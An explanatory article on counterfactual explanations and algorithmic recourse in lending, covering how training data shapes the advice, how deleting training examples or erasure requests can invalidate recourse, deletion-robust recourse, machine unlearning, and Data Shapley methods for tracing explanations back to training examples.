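# What Counterfactual Explanations Reveal About Training Data

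## What is a counterfactual explanation, and how does training data enter it?

A counterfactual explanation describes how a person's data would have to differ for a machine-learning model to decide differently about them. The model usually sorts people into two classes, such as loan applicants to approve or reject. A bank fits the model to training examples, which are past cases that each contain an applicant's details and a label for the outcome. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people such explanations during the debate over whether European data-protection law entitles them to an account of automated decisions. In their standard example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them at £45,000. Much of the appeal was that the applicant can use this explanation without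 understanding the model, because even the small neural network in their experiments had 941 weights.

The same applicant would presumably have got the loan at £60,000 too, so the definition needs a way to choose among counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues use the idea of the "closest possible world" from philosophy and choose the smallest change that produces the other decision.

A counterfactual explanation becomes recourse when someone uses it as advice on turning an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, found that "recourse" sometimes means a set of changes a person can make and sometimes the person's ability to get a better outcome from a fixed model. They also separate the question of which profile would have got the loan from the question of what the applicant could do to acquire that profile.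 Answering the second question requires a causal model of the applicant's life, since a new job may raise income and also reset the length of employment. Nearly all the methods below answer only the first question.

The cost of recourse is the size of the recommended change, usually measured as a distance between the person's data and the counterfactual. Artelt and Hammer (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations*, add up the absolute changes across all features. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, prefer to measure the change in percentiles. In their hypothetical example, a rise in monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 moves the applicant from the 40th percentile to the 95th, a cost of 55 percentile points. The cost of the same raise therefore depends on what everyone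 else in the data earns.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model's decision switches. It is a single threshold if income is the only feature, and a line or curve if there are two features. The counterfactual that requires the smallest change sits at the boundary or just past it, so the smallest change a person needs for recourse is roughly their distance from the boundary.

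### Wachter's objective

Training a model means searching for the weights that make its errors on the training examples small. Wachter and colleagues turn this around: they hold the weights fixed and search over the person's data instead. In the form that Artelt and Hammer use, the search is to

minimise over x′: ℓ(h(x′), y′) + C · d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, x′ a candidate counterfactual, h the trained model and y′ the decision the person wants. The prediction loss ℓ shrinks as the model's output at x′ approaches y′. The distance d represents the effort recourse would require. The positive weight C sets how much distance counts relative to the loss. If C is too large, the best x′ stays close to x and the decision doesn't change. If C is very small, distance hardly matters and the change may be larger than necessary.

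Wachter's original version puts the weight on the other term: λ · (h(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). Dividing by λ does not change which x′ is best, so this is the same problem with a squared loss and C = 1/λ. One solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the model's output is close enough to the target. The search can get stuck at a local minimum, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

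Training data enters that formula through the distance, although no training example appears in it explicitly. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of its recorded values from their median. A change of a given size therefore adds less to the distance when the feature varies widely across the data than when it hardly varies.

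Their experiment on law students shows how much this scaling matters. A network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and law school entrance exam score, and the counterfactuals showed what a student would need for an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With the same network throughout, plain squared distance gave a counterfactual with a grade-point average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. Dividing each squared difference by the feature's standard deviation gave 2.9 and 34.1 instead. Using absolute differences and the median absolute deviation left the grade-point average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

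### Two routes into the explanation

Training data affects a counterfactual explanation in two ways. It always has an indirect effect through the model, because the training examples determine where the decision boundary lies, and the boundary determines which changes flip the decision. It may also have a direct effect, if the explanation method uses the data while searching for a counterfactual. If D is the training data and h_D is the model fitted to it, a method that uses only the model computes a function E(x, h_D) for an input x, and a method that also uses the data computes E(x, h_D, D).

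To tell the two apart, one can freeze the model and alter only the data available to the explanation method. Any resulting change in the advice comes directly from that data. The grade-point average of 8.4 is an example, since only the distance measure changed. In the same experiment, the changes to race also depended on the model. Wachter and colleagues present five students, two Black and three white. The final counterfactuals for both Black students combined a higher exam score with a change of race to white, while none of the white students' counterfactuals changed race. The choice of distance affects whether race appears among the changes, but changing race could help only because the network had learned from its training examples to score Black students lower.

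Published descriptions of these methods can obscure the direct route by which training data enters. A table in the survey by Karimi and colleagues lists Wachter's method as needing access only to the model's gradients, meaning how its output responds to small changes in each input. That is true of the search, but someone still has to compute the median absolute deviations from data.

### How the methods find a counterfactual

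Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort methods for generating counterfactuals into two families in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*. Perturbation-based methods change the person's data step by step until the decision switches. Instance-based methods build the counterfactual from real training examples or return one of those examples as the counterfactual.

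Wachter's method is perturbation-based and depends on the training data mainly through the model's decision boundary. It uses the data directly only through summary figures, which scale distances and, in an experiment on diabetes risk, kept each variable within its range in the training data.

DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, extends this method to return several counterfactuals at once. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, add a term to the objective that rewards differences among them. For two counterfactuals at distance s from each other, the reward is 1 − 1/(1 + s)², which is zero when they coincide and approaches one as they move apart. They also replace the squared loss, which keeps rewarding a counterfactual for moving deeper into the approved region, with one that falls to zero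 a little past the threshold. DiCE uses the training data directly to compute the same median absolute deviations. It also depends on the data through the decision boundary, and some of its output shows this. In a census dataset, one suggestion for earning over $50,000 included getting married, which Mothilal and colleagues attributed to married people in the data having higher incomes. Babaei and colleagues describe an instance-based variant that searches a tree built on the training data and returns the closest record already in the desired class.

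The simplest instance-based method uses the nearest unlike neighbour, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) defines as the closest point in the training set that receives a different prediction from the model. *DisCERN* (2021), which builds its own explanations from such neighbours, suggests that they should yield short lists of changes, because a neighbour close to the boundary should differ from the person in few ways that matter. Both routes apply here, because the method picks from the records in the training set and uses the model's predictions to determine which of them qualify.

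Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, argue for using real records rather than what they call "blind" perturbation, because a real case is at least possible. Their example is an app that predicts whether a drinker is over the limit for driving. A man of 80 kg who has drunk six units in an hour on an empty stomach learns something from a record that matches his except that the drinking took an hour and a half. He learns much less from the record of a woman who drank 6.5 units over three hours on a full stomach. Helpful records turned out to be scarce. In nearly all of 20 standard datasets, pairs from opposite sides of the boundary that differed in at most two features made up under 1% of all pairs. Most pairs are between people who have little in common, so this figure probably understates how often a person's nearest neighbour would be similar enough to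 help. It also counts two incomes a pound apart as different, although allowing a 1% tolerance did not raise it much.

*NICE*, or Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021), gets round the scarcity by copying only some of the neighbour's values. The algorithm first finds the nearest correctly classified training example with the other prediction, then copies its values into the person's data one feature at a time. At each step it tries every feature on which the two still differ, keeps the copy that scores best and stops once the decision flips. It always finds a counterfactual, because in the worst case it copies everything and arrives at the neighbour itself. Different scoring rules favour few changes, short distances or resemblance to the training data. A version without this optimisation, NICE(none), returns the neighbour unchanged, which creates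 a privacy risk because the recipient sees somebody's actual record.

Prototype-guided search lies between the families. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, keep an objective like Wachter's and add a penalty for distance from a prototype, a typical member of the other class. To build the prototype, they label a sample of the training data with the model and compress each record into a short numerical code with a neural network called an encoder. They then average the codes of the few members of the class nearest to the record being explained. Without an encoder, they use a nearby record of the other class as the prototype. In their example, the model values a house below £500,000. Adding bedrooms alone may raise the valuation above that threshold, but the resulting house still has the floor area of a cheaper one. The prototype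 steers the search towards houses that really sell in the higher bracket. The training data therefore shapes both the model's decision boundary and the prototype that guides the search.

C-CHVAE goes furthest in modelling the data. Pawelczyk and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each record into a code and a decoder rebuilds the record from it. To explain a decision, the method encodes the person's record, samples codes at growing distances from it, decodes each into a candidate and checks the model's decision on that candidate. Features the person cannot change, such as age, stay fixed and help guide the search. The training data shapes both the model's decision boundary and the autoencoder, which tends to produce candidates that resemble records in the data. In a test on artificial data with three clusters, two perturbation-based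 methods moved some points across the boundary into a region with no data, while most of C-CHVAE's counterfactuals landed where there was data. The trade-off was that its suggestions tended to require larger shifts in percentiles on two real credit datasets.

### A loan example with class averages

Suppose a bank has six past applicants. It rejected the three with incomes of 20, 30 and 40 thousand and approved the three with incomes of 50, 60 and 70 thousand. Its model sets the approval threshold midway between the average rejected income and the average approved income, at (30 + 60)/2 = 45 thousand. An applicant who earns 38 thousand would need to earn 7 thousand more to be approved.

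Now a clerk adds one record with an income of 110 and mistakenly labels it "rejected". The rejected average rises to (20 + 30 + 40 + 110)/4 = 50, the threshold moves to 55, and the same applicant now needs 17 more in income.

| | Six records | With the mislabelled 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 45 | 55 |
| Gain needed from 38 to the threshold | 7 | 17 |
| Nearest record that the model approves | 50 | 60 |
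| Gain needed from 38 to match that record | 12 | 22 |
| Median absolute deviation of income | 15 | 20 |

The bad record is 72 away from the applicant, too far to count as a neighbour. It has its effect by shifting the average, and a rule built on averages is unusually sensitive to such outliers.

The record at 50 is now below the threshold. A search that used the recorded labels would still return it as the nearest approved applicant, and someone who followed that advice would be refused again. NICE avoids this by considering only records that the model correctly predicts to be in the other class.

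In the six-record example, hiding only the record at 50 from the explanation method, while keeping the threshold at 45, isolates the direct route. The applicant is still 7 from the boundary, but the nearest unlike neighbour is now at 60, so the advised gain rises from 12 to 22. Scaling the distances has a separate effect. In raw income, the mislabelled record raises the gain needed to cross the boundary from 7 to 17, a factor of about 2.4. In Wachter's scaled units, that gain rises from 7/15 to 17/20, a factor of only about 1.8, because the record that raised the threshold also widened the spread of incomes, which made each unit of income count for less.

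### From data to explanation, and back

An applicant who must gain 17 may well want to know why the figure is so high, and the reason is a clerk's mistake in somebody else's file. Artelt and Hammer pose the general problem of finding the training examples whose removal would substantially change an explanation or its cost. People can also use an explanation to infer facts about the data. Someone who knows the bank's rule and learns that the threshold is 45 can work out that the two class averages add up to 90. Someone whose explanation is the nearest unlike neighbour, at 50, learns that an applicant with that income is in the bank's files. Babaei and colleagues study an outsider who has no access to the model and tries to work out from a collection of counterfactuals alone whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

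## How far can one training example move the recourse a person is offered?

In the bank example, one mislabelled record more than doubled the gain an applicant needed, partly because the bank's rule relied on averages. For linear regression, a far more common model, an exact formula gives the effect of removing one training example and shows which examples matter most.

Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, apply this question to a problem that lenders could face in practice. An applicant receives recourse and starts acting on it. Meanwhile, another customer asks the lender to delete their data, the lender refits the model without it, and the decision boundary moves. The applicant may then do everything the lender recommended and still be refused.

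### Deleting one example from a linear regression

A linear regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Let X be the table of training examples, with one row per person, and Y the list of their recorded outcomes. The least-squares weights w minimize the sum of squared errors, so they satisfy X′X w = X′Y, where X′ is X with its rows and columns swapped.

Now remove example i, which has features x_i and outcome y_i, and call the refitted weights w − d. The removal takes x_i x_i′ away from X′X and x_i y_i away from X′Y, so the new weights satisfy

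(X′X − x_i x_i′)(w − d) = X′Y − x_i y_i

Expanding this and cancelling X′X w against X′Y leaves X′X d = x_i (r_i + x_i′d). Here r_i = y_i − x_i′w is the residual, the original model's error on example i. Multiplying both sides by x_i′(X′X)⁻¹ gives x_i′d = h_ii (r_i + x_i′d), where h_ii = x_i′(X′X)⁻¹x_i. Solving for x_i′d and substituting it back gives the change in the weights:

d = (X′X)⁻¹ x_i · r_i / (1 − h_ii)

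Pawelczyk and colleagues credit this result, which measures the influence of example i on the weights, to a 1974 paper by Rupert Miller. Statisticians call h_ii the leverage. It lies between 0 and 1 and is high when x_i is unlike the other rows.

Dividing by 1 − h_ii turns the residual into the error the model would make on example i if it had been fitted without that example. For an unusual example, this error is much larger than the residual because the example has pulled the fit towards itself. The most influential examples are therefore both atypical and badly fitted. An atypical example that lies exactly where the others predict has a residual of zero, and deleting it changes nothing.

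A line through the origin fitted to the points (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 4) has slope 14/14 = 1, because the squares of the inputs add up to 14 and so do the products of inputs and outcomes. The third point has residual 4 − 3 = 1 and leverage 9/14. The formula gives d = (3/14) · 1/(1 − 9/14) = 0.6, so the slope without that point is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Refitting to the other two points directly gives the same slope, 2/5.

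Suppose a person is at 1 on this scale and needs a score of 2. With the original slope, the lender tells them to reach 2.

| Deleted point | Residual | Leverage | New slope | Score at 2 after deletion | Position now needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | 1/14 | 1.08 | 2.15 | 1.86 |
| (2, 1) | −1 | 4/14 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.67 |
| (3, 4) | 1 | 9/14 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5 |

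All three residuals have the same size, so the differences in influence come entirely from where the points lie. If the third point is deleted, the position this person worked towards scores 0.8 and they must reach 5 instead, which raises the cost of recourse from 1 to 4. Deleting either of the other points would have helped them slightly.

With only three examples, each one has a large influence. As a dataset grows, X′X grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so the influence of an ordinary example shrinks towards zero. Whether one example among thousands can still make a recourse fail depends on how extreme the example is and how far above the target score the recourse would put the person.

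### Two measures of instability

Pawelczyk and colleagues define two measures of what a deletion does to recourse. Write x̌ for the profile the lender recommended, f for the original model and f₋ for the refitted one. *Recourse outcome instability* is the change in the score of the recommended profile:

Δ = |f(x̌) − f₋(x̌)|

*Recourse action instability* is the distance between the old recommendation and the new one, x̌₋, which the lender would compute from the refitted model:

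Φ = ‖x̌ − x̌₋‖

Outcome instability matters to an applicant who has already acted on the advice, and action instability to one who asks again what is needed. Deleting the third point in the example gives Δ = |2 − 0.8| = 1.2 and Φ = |2 − 5| = 3.

Δ ignores the direction of a change, so it can be large even when the change helps the applicant. Deleting (2, 1), for example, gives Δ = 0.4 in the applicant's favour. In their experiments, Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore convert scores to pass or fail and count a recourse as invalid only if the recommended profile drops back below the target.

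For linear regression, outcome instability after one deletion has a simple upper bound:

Δ ≤ ‖x̌‖ · max_i ‖d_i‖

The score of x̌ is w′x̌, so deleting example i changes it by d_i′x̌, which cannot exceed the length of d_i times the length of x̌. In the example, the largest influence is 0.6 and the recommended position is 2, so the bound is 1.2, the same as the change caused by deleting the third point. The bound is exact here because there is only one feature, but with many features it may be much larger than the actual change. For instance, if a deletion changes only the weight on existing debt, the score of a profile with no debt stays the same.

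A more general bound on action instability holds for any model whose recourse varies smoothly with its weights. This bound is the length of d multiplied by the average sensitivity of the recourse to the weights along the straight path from the old weights to the new ones. In the example, a slope of w requires the person to move by 2/w − 1, and the sensitivity of that distance to the slope is 2/w². The sensitivity is 2 when the slope is 1 and 12.5 when the slope is 0.4. Its average along the path is 5, so the bound is 0.6 × 5 = 3, which again matches the actual change.

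The rise from 2 to 12.5 explains why deleting the third point made recourse so much harder. When the slope is shallow, each extra unit of score requires a bigger change from the applicant, and each further loss of slope increases that change by more than the last. Pawelczyk and colleagues also derive a simpler bound for linear models, which likewise grows as the weights shrink, but it assumes a target score of zero, so it doesn't cover this example.

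### Wide neural networks

Ordinary neural networks have no exact deletion formula. Pawelczyk and colleagues get round this with the theory of neural tangent kernels, which describes how a network behaves as its hidden layer becomes infinitely wide. Under suitable conditions, training such a network is equivalent to a much simpler procedure called kernel ridge regression. The prediction for a new person is a weighted sum of their similarities to all the training examples:

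f(x) = Σ_i K(x, x_i) α_i, with α = (K + βI)⁻¹Y

K(x, x_i) measures the similarity between records x and x_i, which depends on their lengths and the angle between them. The matrix K holds the similarities among the training examples, and I is the identity matrix. Each training example has its own weight α_i, and β limits the size of the weights.

Deleting example i changes the weights by d_i = k_i (k_i′Y)/k_ii, where k_i is column i of (K + βI)⁻¹ and k_ii is its i-th entry. The product k_i′Y equals α_i, and α_i/k_ii is the error on example i when the model is fit without it. As in the linear formula, the change is this error multiplied by a vector, here k_i, that determines how the error spreads through the weights. The bound on outcome instability also keeps its form, with x̌ replaced by its similarities to the training examples.

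### Searching for the most damaging deletions

Finding the worst single deletion only requires trying each example in turn. Finding the worst set of several is much harder, because influences do not simply add up. Suppose the data held two copies of (3, 4). The slope would be 26/23, or about 1.13. Deleting one copy would lower it to 1, and deleting the second would lower it to 0.4. The first copy looks almost harmless as long as the other is there to hold the line up. (Data Shapley scores deal with such overlaps by averaging an example's contribution over many orders of adding the data.)

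For models in general, the search for the worst set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two approximate searches. The greedy search computes the model without each example in turn, deletes the example whose absence invalidates the most recourses, refits, and repeats. The gradient search gives every training example a weight between zero and one, then adjusts all the weights together to increase instability, with a penalty on the number of examples removed. For models without a closed-form solution, such as logistic regression, both searches can estimate the refitted model's parameters with the infinitesimal jackknife, a first-order approximation.

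The main experiments used two datasets. One came from a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, and the models predicted average first-year grades. The other, Heloc, covered home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on a house, and the models predicted a repayment score. Anyone who scored below the median needed recourse. The researchers generated it with Wachter's method, DiCE and CEM, which uses a generative model to keep recourse close to realistic data. They deleted up to 14 training examples, refitted the model and counted how many recommended profiles had fallen back below the median.

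The paper reports its main result inconsistently. According to the abstract, removing as few as two training examples can invalidate up to 95% of all recourses. The list of contributions gives the same percentage for a single example. The results section gives five examples for linear models and roughly nine for the wide-network model. The figures of five and nine are the safest to use because the paper names the model class and describes the experiment for each. Even five records are a tiny fraction of a dataset the size of the law-school survey.

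Pawelczyk and colleagues also deleted examples at random as a baseline. They plot its rates without stating them in the text, but report that their search was always much more effective. Linear models were more fragile than the wide-network model under the worst deletions but slightly more robust under random ones. The researchers also took the damaging examples they had found for the wide-network model and deleted them from the training data of a real network with 10,000 hidden units. This invalidated up to 30 percentage points more recourses than random deletion did, so the theory applies to some extent to finite networks.

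The way the methods search probably explains much of why so few records can undo almost everyone's recourse. The experiments gave distance almost no weight in the objective, and the software stopped as soon as it found a profile that reached the target. Many recommended profiles would then have been only just above the median, where a slight fall in scores is enough to make them fail. The 95% figure counts people who narrowly miss the target the same as those who miss it by a lot, so it measures how many people's advice fails but is little guide to how much more they would have to do.

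These are also worst cases because the greedy search uses every training example and every recourse to pick the deletions that do the most harm. No ordinary group of customers could coordinate like that. If ten people chosen at random leave a dataset of 20,000, any particular record has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being removed, and the chance of losing all five of the most damaging records is negligible.

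An attacker could come closer to the worst case. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) notes, for example, that deletion requests may be part of an attack.

 Experiments in the same paper also found that deletions can seriously degrade a model without any elaborate attack behind them.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest training without the most damaging examples. When they removed the 15 worst and ran their search again, the invalidation rate fell by up to 6 percentage points. The gain was modest, presumably because other examples then became the most damaging. They also conjecture that differential privacy would stabilise recourse, since it limits the effect of any one record.

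### When does an erasure request change the model?

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data-protection law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased. The right applies on six grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, and has five exceptions. A lender might refuse a request because another law requires it to keep the record, or because it needs the record for a legal claim.

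Erasure requests are rarer than the worst-case experiments might suggest. The European Data Protection Board (2026) surveyed 764 organisations for *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers*. Most had received no erasure request in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. But more than half were public bodies, and large organisations generally get more requests, so a big lender may well get more than these respondents typically did. Seven national authorities also found that vulnerable people and their parents or guardians made a disproportionate share of requests. If such people also have unusual records, deleting their data would change a model more than random deletions do, but the survey has no data on that.

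Erasing a record from a database does not change a model that the lender has already trained on it. In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) review the legal and technical literature and find that many regard full retraining as the most compliant response. Some legal scholars argue that Article 17 supports a person's demand for retraining, while the French data-protection authority, CNIL, accepts that high costs may justify a refusal.

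In *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024), CNIL asks organisations to consider retraining whenever it is not disproportionate, and allows them to do it periodically so that one run covers several requests. Recourse advice would then hold between runs, but a new run might invalidate it for many people at once. Under the guidance, these rights apply to a model only if it is not anonymous. A linear regression with a dozen weights, fitted to thousands of people, could well count as anonymous. The kernel model above is less likely to, because it needs the training records themselves to make a prediction.

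A lender could avoid the problem by promising to approve anyone who follows its advice within, say, six months, whatever score the new model gives them. This would protect the applicant, but the deleted record would still affect decisions through the old advice. Legal scholars cited by Pawelczyk and colleagues have argued that continuing to use a model that relies on deleted data could be illegal, and the same objection might apply to such a promise.

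### Recourse that survives deletions

Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023) try to resolve the conflict by preparing for deletions before they happen. Their method, ROCERF, looks for the closest profile that the model would still approve after any k deletions:

minimise over x: ‖x − x₀‖, subject to f_S(x) ≥ 0 for every set S of k deleted examples

Here x₀ is the applicant's current profile and f_S is the model refitted without the examples in S. A score of zero or more means approval. Solving this directly is impractical because there are about 8 trillion ways to delete just five of 1,000 records, and each requires refitting the model.

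ROCERF therefore estimates the refitted models. To a first approximation, deleting example i changes the score at x by (1/n) β(x)′H⁻¹g_i. In this expression n is the number of training examples, g_i is the gradient of the loss on example i, H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and β(x) is the sensitivity of the score to the model's parameters. The estimated effects of several deletions simply add up. To find the worst k deletions for a given profile, the method computes all n effects and takes the k most negative. The trillions of constraints then reduce to one:

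f(x) + (1/n) · (sum of the k most negative effects at x) ≥ δ

The margin δ allows for errors in the approximation, and the three-point example shows why it may be needed. To be exactly prepared for the worst single deletion, the person would have to reach 5 at the outset, a move of 4 instead of 1. The first-order estimate leaves out the division by 1 − h_ii, so it gives a loss of slope of 3/14, or about 0.21, when the true loss is 0.6. Without a margin, the recommended position would be about 2.55, which would score only 1.02 after the deletion. The error is this large because one deletion removes a third of the data and the deleted point has high leverage. The approximation is usually much better in a large dataset.

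For regularised logistic regression, Krishna and colleagues prove that a suitable δ makes the recourse valid after every possible deletion of k examples, provided that a solution exists. They also bound the price:

cost of robust recourse ≤ cost of ordinary recourse + kC / (n‖θ‖)

Here θ is the vector of the model's parameters and C is a constant that does not depend on n. If the number of deletions stays the same, the extra cost therefore vanishes as the dataset grows. A similar guarantee covers some nonlinear models, but it needs smoothness assumptions that Krishna and colleagues admit are strong for complex neural networks.

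They tested ROCERF on German Credit (1,000 loan customers), COMPAS (18,876 criminal defendants) and Adult (48,842 people in a census dataset). They set k to 0.5% of the training data and δ to zero, deleted between 0.5% and 5% of the examples at random, and repeated each test 100 times. With logistic regression, ROCERF's recourse remained valid in every trial in almost all settings. Wachter's method required the smallest changes on all three datasets, but its recourse was significantly less likely to remain valid than any other method's, even when only 0.5% of the data was deleted. Random deletions can therefore also invalidate recourse, at least when it stops right at the decision boundary.

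The table gives the average straight-line distance from a person's original features to the recourse offered. ROAR is an earlier method that guards against small changes in the model's parameters, whatever their cause.

| Model and method | German Credit | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Wachter's method | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.04 |
| Logistic regression, ROAR | 1.45 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
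| Logistic regression, ROCERF | 1.35 | 0.87 | 1.14 |
| Neural network, Wachter's method | 1.18 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Neural network, ROAR | 3.84 | 1.09 | 4.07 |
| Neural network, ROCERF | 2.76 | 3.07 | 4.06 |

With logistic regression, protection raised the cost of recourse by about 10% on Adult, 12% on COMPAS and 65% on German Credit. With neural networks, it multiplied the cost by two to four, and the results were less consistent. The German Credit network rejected only 27 people in the test set. After larger deletions, every method reached 100% validity there, probably because the boundary had moved so far that all 27 recommended profiles were approved.

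Krishna and colleagues also ran a greedy search for the most damaging deletions, like the one in the earlier study. With logistic regression, ROCERF's recourse stayed fully valid on all three datasets as long as the deletions did not exceed 0.5% of the data, the limit it was set to withstand. This is good evidence that erasure and recourse can coexist for simple models with plenty of data. However, the protection makes recourse harder for every applicant, including the many whose advice no deletion would have invalidated.

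A lender may also refit its model for reasons other than erasure. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, point out that when many applicants follow recourse advice, their new records can shift the data and, after a refit, the decision boundary. Recourse designed to survive deletions is not guaranteed to survive that shift. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) addresses recourse under any model change up to a given size. Setting that size to the largest ‖d_i‖ from the influence formula covers any single deletion. However, recourse that withstands every model change of that size may require more of the applicant than necessary, since deleting a record could never produce most of those changes.

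### Machine unlearning

Retraining a large model for every deletion request takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, which tries to produce the model that retraining would, but with less computation. Some methods reproduce that model exactly, and others approximate it. Krishna and colleagues expect their guarantee to also hold for any unlearning method that approximates retraining well.

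Recent work gives reasons for caution about that condition. Grasshoff and colleagues report that models usually perform worse after unlearning than after retraining, and that some subgroups can be affected more than others. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) uses "counterfactual" differently, to mean the training history that would have occurred without the deleted data. Its method certifies each deletion separately, but the certificates together do not guarantee that the final model is close to one retrained on all the remaining data. A lender could therefore hold a valid certificate for each of many deletion requests and still not know whether Krishna's condition was met.

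When one person's data is deleted, people who never asked for a deletion can lose privacy as well as recourse. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that this loss of privacy can happen even with perfect retraining.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much recourse remains valid after unlearning. In the three-point example, an approximate method that relied on the first-order estimate would leave the slope at 0.79 after deleting the third point, and the lender would tell the applicant to reach 2.55. If the lender later retrained the model in full, the slope would drop to 0.4 and the deletion would invalidate the applicant's recourse a second time, because they would now need to reach 5.

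## How can an explanation be traced to the training examples that shaped it?

The deletion formula starts from a training example and gives its effect on the model. Someone puzzled by an explanation starts from the effect and wants to know which examples produced it. Artelt and Hammer, who knew of no earlier work on the question, describe the goal as an "explanation of the explanation". A lender who knew which records led to a strange piece of advice could check them and correct any errors. In *Who Dunit?*, a talk about the method, Artelt (2024) listed wrong labels, poisoned data and information leaks among the problems such a search might uncover.

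### What makes an example influential

Let D be the training data and z_D the explanation that comes from a model trained on D. Artelt and Hammer say that a subset D_infl of the training data has a strong influence on the explanation if

|Ψ(z_D, z_{D∖D_infl})| ≫ 0

Here z_{D∖D_infl} is the explanation after retraining without that subset, and Ψ measures how much two explanations differ. The explanation can be a counterfactual, in which case Ψ might be the distance between the old and new counterfactuals. It can also be a number calculated from many counterfactuals, such as the average cost of recourse. In the bank example, the applicant needs a gain of 17 with the mislabelled record in the data and 7 without it, so the record's influence on the cost of recourse is 10. The definition sets no minimum size for the change, so in practice one ranks the examples and takes as many from the top as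 seem useful.

Removing each example in turn and retraining would apply this definition directly to single examples, but a neural network would need one training run per example. This method also gives misleading results when examples overlap. With a second copy of (3, 4) added to the three-point line, deleting just one copy barely changed the slope.

### Data Shapley

Artelt and Hammer therefore build on Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, developed to put a value on each person's contribution to a model. It adapts a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's reward among its members. Let V(S) be the quality of a model trained on a subset S of the n training examples, usually its accuracy on separate test data. The score of example i is

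φ_i = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out example i, and the term in square brackets is the improvement from adding i to that subset. C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such subsets of size |S|, so the formula averages the improvement within each size and then across sizes. The score also equals the average change in V when i is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the examples one at a time.

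This deals with the two copies of (3, 4). Let V be the slope of the line, or zero when there is no data. Each copy then scores 0.58, because in half of all orders it is added before the other and has a large effect.

Ghorbani and Zou require a fair score to meet three conditions. An example that never changes V should score zero, two interchangeable examples should score the same, and if V is the sum of two measures, an example's score should be the sum of its scores under each. The change in V from deleting one example meets all three conditions, so they don't single out the Shapley formula, contrary to Ghorbani and Zou's conclusion. The formula is unique only if the scores of all the examples must also add up to V(D) − V(∅), the difference in V between training on everything and training on nothing. For the four points above, the Shapley scores add up to the full slope of 1.13, while the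 effects of the four single deletions add up to only 0.08.

Computing the scores exactly would require training a model on every subset, and even 1,000 examples have far too many subsets for that. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders of the examples and stop adding examples once V is close to its final value. A faster version avoids retraining by going through the shuffled examples once and taking one gradient step on each, a small change to the weights that reduces the model's error on that example.

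They tested the scores on three datasets after deliberately mislabelling 10% or 20% of the examples. The mislabelled examples had some of the lowest scores, so inspecting the data from the lowest score up found them early. With two of the three models, ranking the examples by the effect of deleting each one worked about as well as inspecting at random.

### From accuracy to explanations

Artelt and Hammer keep the fast version and replace accuracy with the explanation. Their algorithm works as follows:

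1. Give the network random weights and compute the explanation.
2. Shuffle the training examples.
3. Take the next example and adjust the weights with one gradient step on it.
4. Recompute the explanation and credit the change to that example.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every example has had its turn, then reshuffle and go through the data again, for K passes in all.
6. Start again from new random weights, N times over, and average each example's credits.

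Suppose the explanation is a cost of recourse, which is c₀ at the start of a pass and c_j after the j-th update. The credits for that pass are the successive differences, and everything between the first cost and the last cancels:

(c₁ − c₀) + (c₂ − c₁) + … + (c_n − c_{n−1}) = c_n − c₀

If three updates take the cost from 6 to 9, then to 8 and then to 12, the algorithm assigns them credits of 3, −1 and 4, which add up to the total change of 6.

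Over K passes, the credits add up to the difference between the recourse cost under the trained network and the cost under its random starting weights. This is an odd baseline, since an applicant would have no reason to compare the trained network with an untrained one. The baseline matters less when the aim is only to rank the examples.

The cancellation also depends on Ψ being a signed difference. If Ψ is a distance, a counterfactual income that moves from 45 to 55 and then back to 50 produces credits of 10 and 5, which add up to 15 although the net change is 5. A distance would also give the same credit to an example that raised the recommended income and one that lowered it by the same amount. Artelt and Hammer use the signed difference in the cost of recourse, so a large positive credit marks an example that raised that cost.

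With a single pass, this is Ghorbani and Zou's fast method with a different V. From the second pass on, the network has already learned from every example, so the credit measures the effect of training on an example again rather than the difference between a model trained with it and one trained without it, which was the original idea.

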